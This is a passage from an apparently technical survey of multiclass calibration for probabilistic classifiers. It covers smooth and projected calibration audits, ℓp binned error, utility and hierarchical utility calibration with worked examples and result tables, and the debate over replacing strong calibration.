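Projected smooth calibration is stricter. It gives each class k its own weight φ_k(a_k · f(X)), where the entries of the vector a_k lie between −1 and 1. The auditor can therefore look for errors that vary with any weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, and can detect those of the six-row classifier. A strategy based on the probability of class 3 minus that of class 2 scores about 0.027.

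The auditing method is surprisingly simple. A polynomial of degree proportional to 1/α approximates any allowed φ closely enough, and a kernel built from powers of the inner product p · q handles all such polynomials without listing their terms. For each class, the test function at a prediction p is then a weighted sum of the observed errors:

w_k(p) ∝ Σ_i (y_ik − f_k(x_i)) κ(f(x_i), p).

The auditor does not have to solve an optimisation problem. It only has to compute similarities, as in the kernel tests. The cost depends on how sharply the test functions may change:

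| Weight given to each class | Samples for an audit | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual function of one weighted sum (projected smooth calibration) | K^O(1/α) | K^O(1/α) |
| S-shaped curve with steepness L in one weighted sum | K^O(L log(L/α)) | K^O(L log(L/α)) |
| Sharp threshold on one weighted sum | polynomial in K | not polynomial, under the assumption above |
| Any gradual function of the whole vector (full smooth calibration) | exponential in K | exponential in K |

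The bound in the top row is polynomial in K only because α is fixed. The theorem does not give the constant in the exponent, but if the exponent were exactly 1/α, auditing 100 classes with α = 0.1 would take about 10^20 samples. Gopalan and colleagues show that, under a similar assumption, no auditor runs in time polynomial in both K and 1/α. Restricting the audit to groups of at most s classes reduces the bound by replacing K with s as the base of the power. S-shaped curves are more efficient when L is moderate, but they no longer guarantee that the predictions for each group are close to calibrated ones.

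Smoothness makes auditing feasible but weakens the guarantee. Decision calibration covers a doctor who treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%, because it checks the cases on each side of that exact cutoff. Smooth calibration does not, since predictions close to calibrated ones can still be unsafe to act on. The calibrated predictors for different groups of labels may also be inconsistent with one another. One might be close to the classifier's predictions for "cat or dog" and another for "dog or horse" without any single set of probability vectors producing both. Requiring closeness to one strongly calibrated classifier brings back the exponential bound from the previous section.

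### Giving less weight to rare predictions

Bairaktari and Nguyen relax the error measure in a different way. They divide the predictions into bins by rounding each probability down to a multiple of a small fraction. For each bin and class, they multiply the gap between the average prediction and the class frequency by the share of cases in the bin. The ℓp error is the pth root of the sum of these products, each raised to the power p.

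When p = 1, this is the ordinary binned L1 error, which takes exponentially many samples to control. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single product, for which earlier researchers had found polynomial methods. Bairaktari and Nguyen show that recalibration is possible with polynomially many samples for every p above 1.

The reason is that larger powers shrink the contribution of rare predictions. Within a bin, the absolute gaps add up to at most 2 over the classes. All the bins that hold less than a share τ of the cases therefore contribute at most 2τ^(p−1) to the sum of pth powers. Setting this equal to ε^p gives

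1/τ = 2^(1/(p−1)) / ε^(p/(p−1)).

No more than 1/τ bins can hold a larger share, so the algorithm can concentrate on those. It needs about 1/τ² samples, apart from logarithmic factors, and K enters only through a logarithm. The table gives this figure for ε = 0.1, beside the error of the 20-class fixed-label classifier when each of its vectors has its own bin:

| p | Samples, order of magnitude | Error of the fixed-label classifier |
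|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 100 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 16 million | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 10^28 | 0.5 |
| 1 | exponential in K | 1.8 |

A classifier that is badly wrong at every prediction passes easily at the settings a normal data set can support. A fixed tolerance also becomes more lenient as a classifier spreads its predictions over more vectors. The ℓp error suits a classifier that uses a few common vectors, where large bins matter most, but it gives little protection to someone who receives a rare vector.

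The algorithm improves on earlier ones in two ways. It starts from an existing classifier and keeps the squared loss from rising by more than a small amount, whereas the earlier methods with strong sample bounds built a new classifier and did not preserve accuracy. It also reuses its data across rounds. Because it merges groups of bins but never splits them, it can compute each new estimate from old ones, and the reuse adds only logarithmic factors to the sample bound.

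### Auditing the payoff

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, reduce the problem to one number, the payoff that a user expects. A utility u(p, y) between −1 and 1 gives the payoff from acting on the prediction p when the label is y. The predicted payoff is

v(p) = Σ_k p_k u(p, k).

The utility calibration error is the largest value, over all intervals I, of

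|E[(u(f(X), Y) − v(f(X))) 1{v(f(X)) in I}]|.

Consider the earlier bet on the six-row classifier, which pays 1 for class 1, loses 1 for class 2 and costs 0.1. A user who trusts the predictions enters in rows 3, 5 and 6, where the predicted gains are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The actual gains are 0.2 lower in rows 3 and 6 and 0.2 higher in row 5. An interval from 0.1 to 0.2 captures the two overestimates without the underestimate, and the error is 0.4/6, or about 0.067. (Dividing the payoffs by 1.1, so that they fit the permitted range, makes it 0.061.)

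Searching over all intervals avoids an arbitrary choice of bins and detects opposite errors at different predicted payoffs, which can cancel out in a wide bin. For a single utility, the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on K, and most of the computation is sorting the cases by predicted payoff. Hegazy and colleagues prove that if a user acts whenever the predicted payoff exceeds a threshold, first applying any increasing correction to the predicted payoff can gain the user at most twice the utility calibration error. They also bound how far the predicted payoffs are from calibrated ones, but less tightly. An error of 0.022 gives a bound of 0.44, which is too loose to be informative when payoffs are 0 or 1.

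Accurate expectations do not guarantee good decisions. If a classifier understates the chance of winning, someone who relies on it may decline every bet. They expect a payoff of zero and receive zero, so the utility calibration error is zero, even though every bet would have made money. Decision calibration detects this mistake because it also checks the computed loss of the rule "always bet".

For many users, one can take the largest error over a class of utilities. Finding the utility with the largest error is again computationally hard for rich classes, such as all payoffs that depend only on the label. Hegazy and colleagues therefore separate this task from the easier one of collecting enough data to estimate the error accurately for any utility a user might have. For payoffs that depend only on the label or only on its predicted rank, the easier task takes a number of samples roughly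 proportional to K.

They tested a vision transformer on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The last column below is the worst error over two small classes of utilities, one for single-class probabilities and one for whether the true label is among the k highest-ranked classes:

| Method | Brier score | Binned confidence error | Worst utility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
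| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Auditing loop | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

The auditing loop has the lowest worst-case error, as expected from a method that targets this measure. Hegazy and colleagues write that every method improved the Brier score, but their figures show that the score rose slightly for vector scaling and isotonic regression.

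To examine richer classes, they drew 1,500 utilities at random and plotted the distribution of errors. Vector scaling did best on payoffs that depend on rank and worst on payoffs that depend on the label, so a recalibration method that suits one group of users may not suit another. The plots describe typical random payoffs, but a hospital's payoffs are not random, and their error may fall in the tail of the distribution.

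For two classes, *Panprediction* (2025) describes step calibration as easier to achieve than full calibration while keeping guarantees for decisions. Step calibration compares predictions with outcomes over all cases whose prediction is at most a given threshold. The cases whose predictions fall in an interval are the difference of two such sets, so a small step error implies a small interval error.

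### Errors that cancel along a tree of labels

*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) addresses a weakness of utility calibration. They show that when classes form a tree, such as disease groups that divide into individual diseases, errors at different branches can cancel in the predicted payoff.

For example, suppose a treatment has a utility of 1 for patients with a severe bacterial infection and 0 for everyone else. The classifier gives a 50% chance that an infection is bacterial and a 40% chance that a bacterial infection is severe, so the predicted utility is 0.2. If 80% of these infections are actually bacterial and 25% of the bacterial ones are severe, the true average utility is also 0.2. Correcting the bacterial probability changes the predicted utility by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, and then correcting the severity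 probability changes it by 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.4) = −0.12. The utility calibration error for these patients is zero, but the bacterial probability will mislead a doctor who uses it to choose a test.

Futami and colleagues prove that the difference between actual and predicted payoff is exactly the sum of such contributions, one for each branching point. Their hierarchical error is the largest contribution from a single branching point, over the same intervals of predicted payoff as before, and is zero for a strongly calibrated classifier. The ordinary utility error is at most the hierarchical error times the number of branching points that affect the payoff. Their correction algorithm changes the probabilities at one branching point at a time, and each change lowers the log loss.

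In a simulation with eight classes, correcting only the ordinary utility error left some hierarchical error, no matter how many labels were available. The difference was much smaller on iNaturalist photographs of 30 species. Hierarchical error fell from 0.125 to 0.036 with the ordinary correction and to 0.034 with the new one, and results varied by about 0.01 across models and data splits. Cancellation is therefore possible but seems to have been a minor problem on the photographs. The guaranteed margin for the estimate is wide. Its first term is 16/√n, or 0.16 with 10,000 cases, several times the errors measured after correction.

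### Should strong calibration give way?

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* gives the best argument for requiring strong calibration, but then proposes a substitute. With a strongly calibrated model, a hospital can compute the expected loss of any treatment, including one the developer never considered. This is useful because treatments and costs change, and one developer may sell the same model to many hospitals.

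Gupta and Ramdas argue for top-label calibration on the principle that a guarantee should condition on everything the user is told. By that principle, a user who sees the whole probability vector should get strong calibration, although they consider it infeasible beyond a few classes.

Those who favour replacement answer that the hospital cannot rely on a promise nobody can check. With many classes, a strongly calibrated model and a badly miscalibrated one can produce data that no test can tell apart. Futami and colleagues argue that if the decisions are known beforehand, there is no need to check every way the vector could be wrong. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* says full calibration may be "overkill", since most users choose among a limited number of actions. In the fixed-label world, a doctor with two treatments would compute the average loss almost correctly. Exploiting the errors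 would take a rule nearly as complicated as the list of fixed labels.

Defenders of strong calibration can reply that the weaker requirements change what "trust" means. A patient who receives a particular vector wants to know what happens to patients with that vector, but the weaker requirements average over everyone in the same region, interval or bin. A list of decisions drawn up today may also omit one that matters next year, and Futami and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover decisions outside the chosen utilities. The exponential lower bound is no reason to stop testing for strong calibration, because it applies to the worst case. Kernel tests have rejected strong calibration for real ten-class networks using ordinary amounts of data.

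Supporters of replacing strong calibration can partly answer the problem of unforeseen uses with decision calibration, which limits the number of actions but not the losses. However, no known method can audit decision calibration quickly in every case, and the requirements that are quick to audit need a list of utilities or a generous tolerance. When a kernel test rejects a network, the result does not show which decisions are at risk, and if the test rejects every network, it does little to help a hospital choose one.

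The approach of Hegazy and colleagues lets a developer avoid part of the dispute in practice by keeping a labelled test set on which each user can check their own payoffs as needed, so nobody has to list the payoffs in advance. This works only while the test set still resembles the user's cases. It is also better for finding errors than for fixing them, because a correction made for one user, such as a hospital, changes the probability vectors that all the others receive, and they would have to check their payoffs again.
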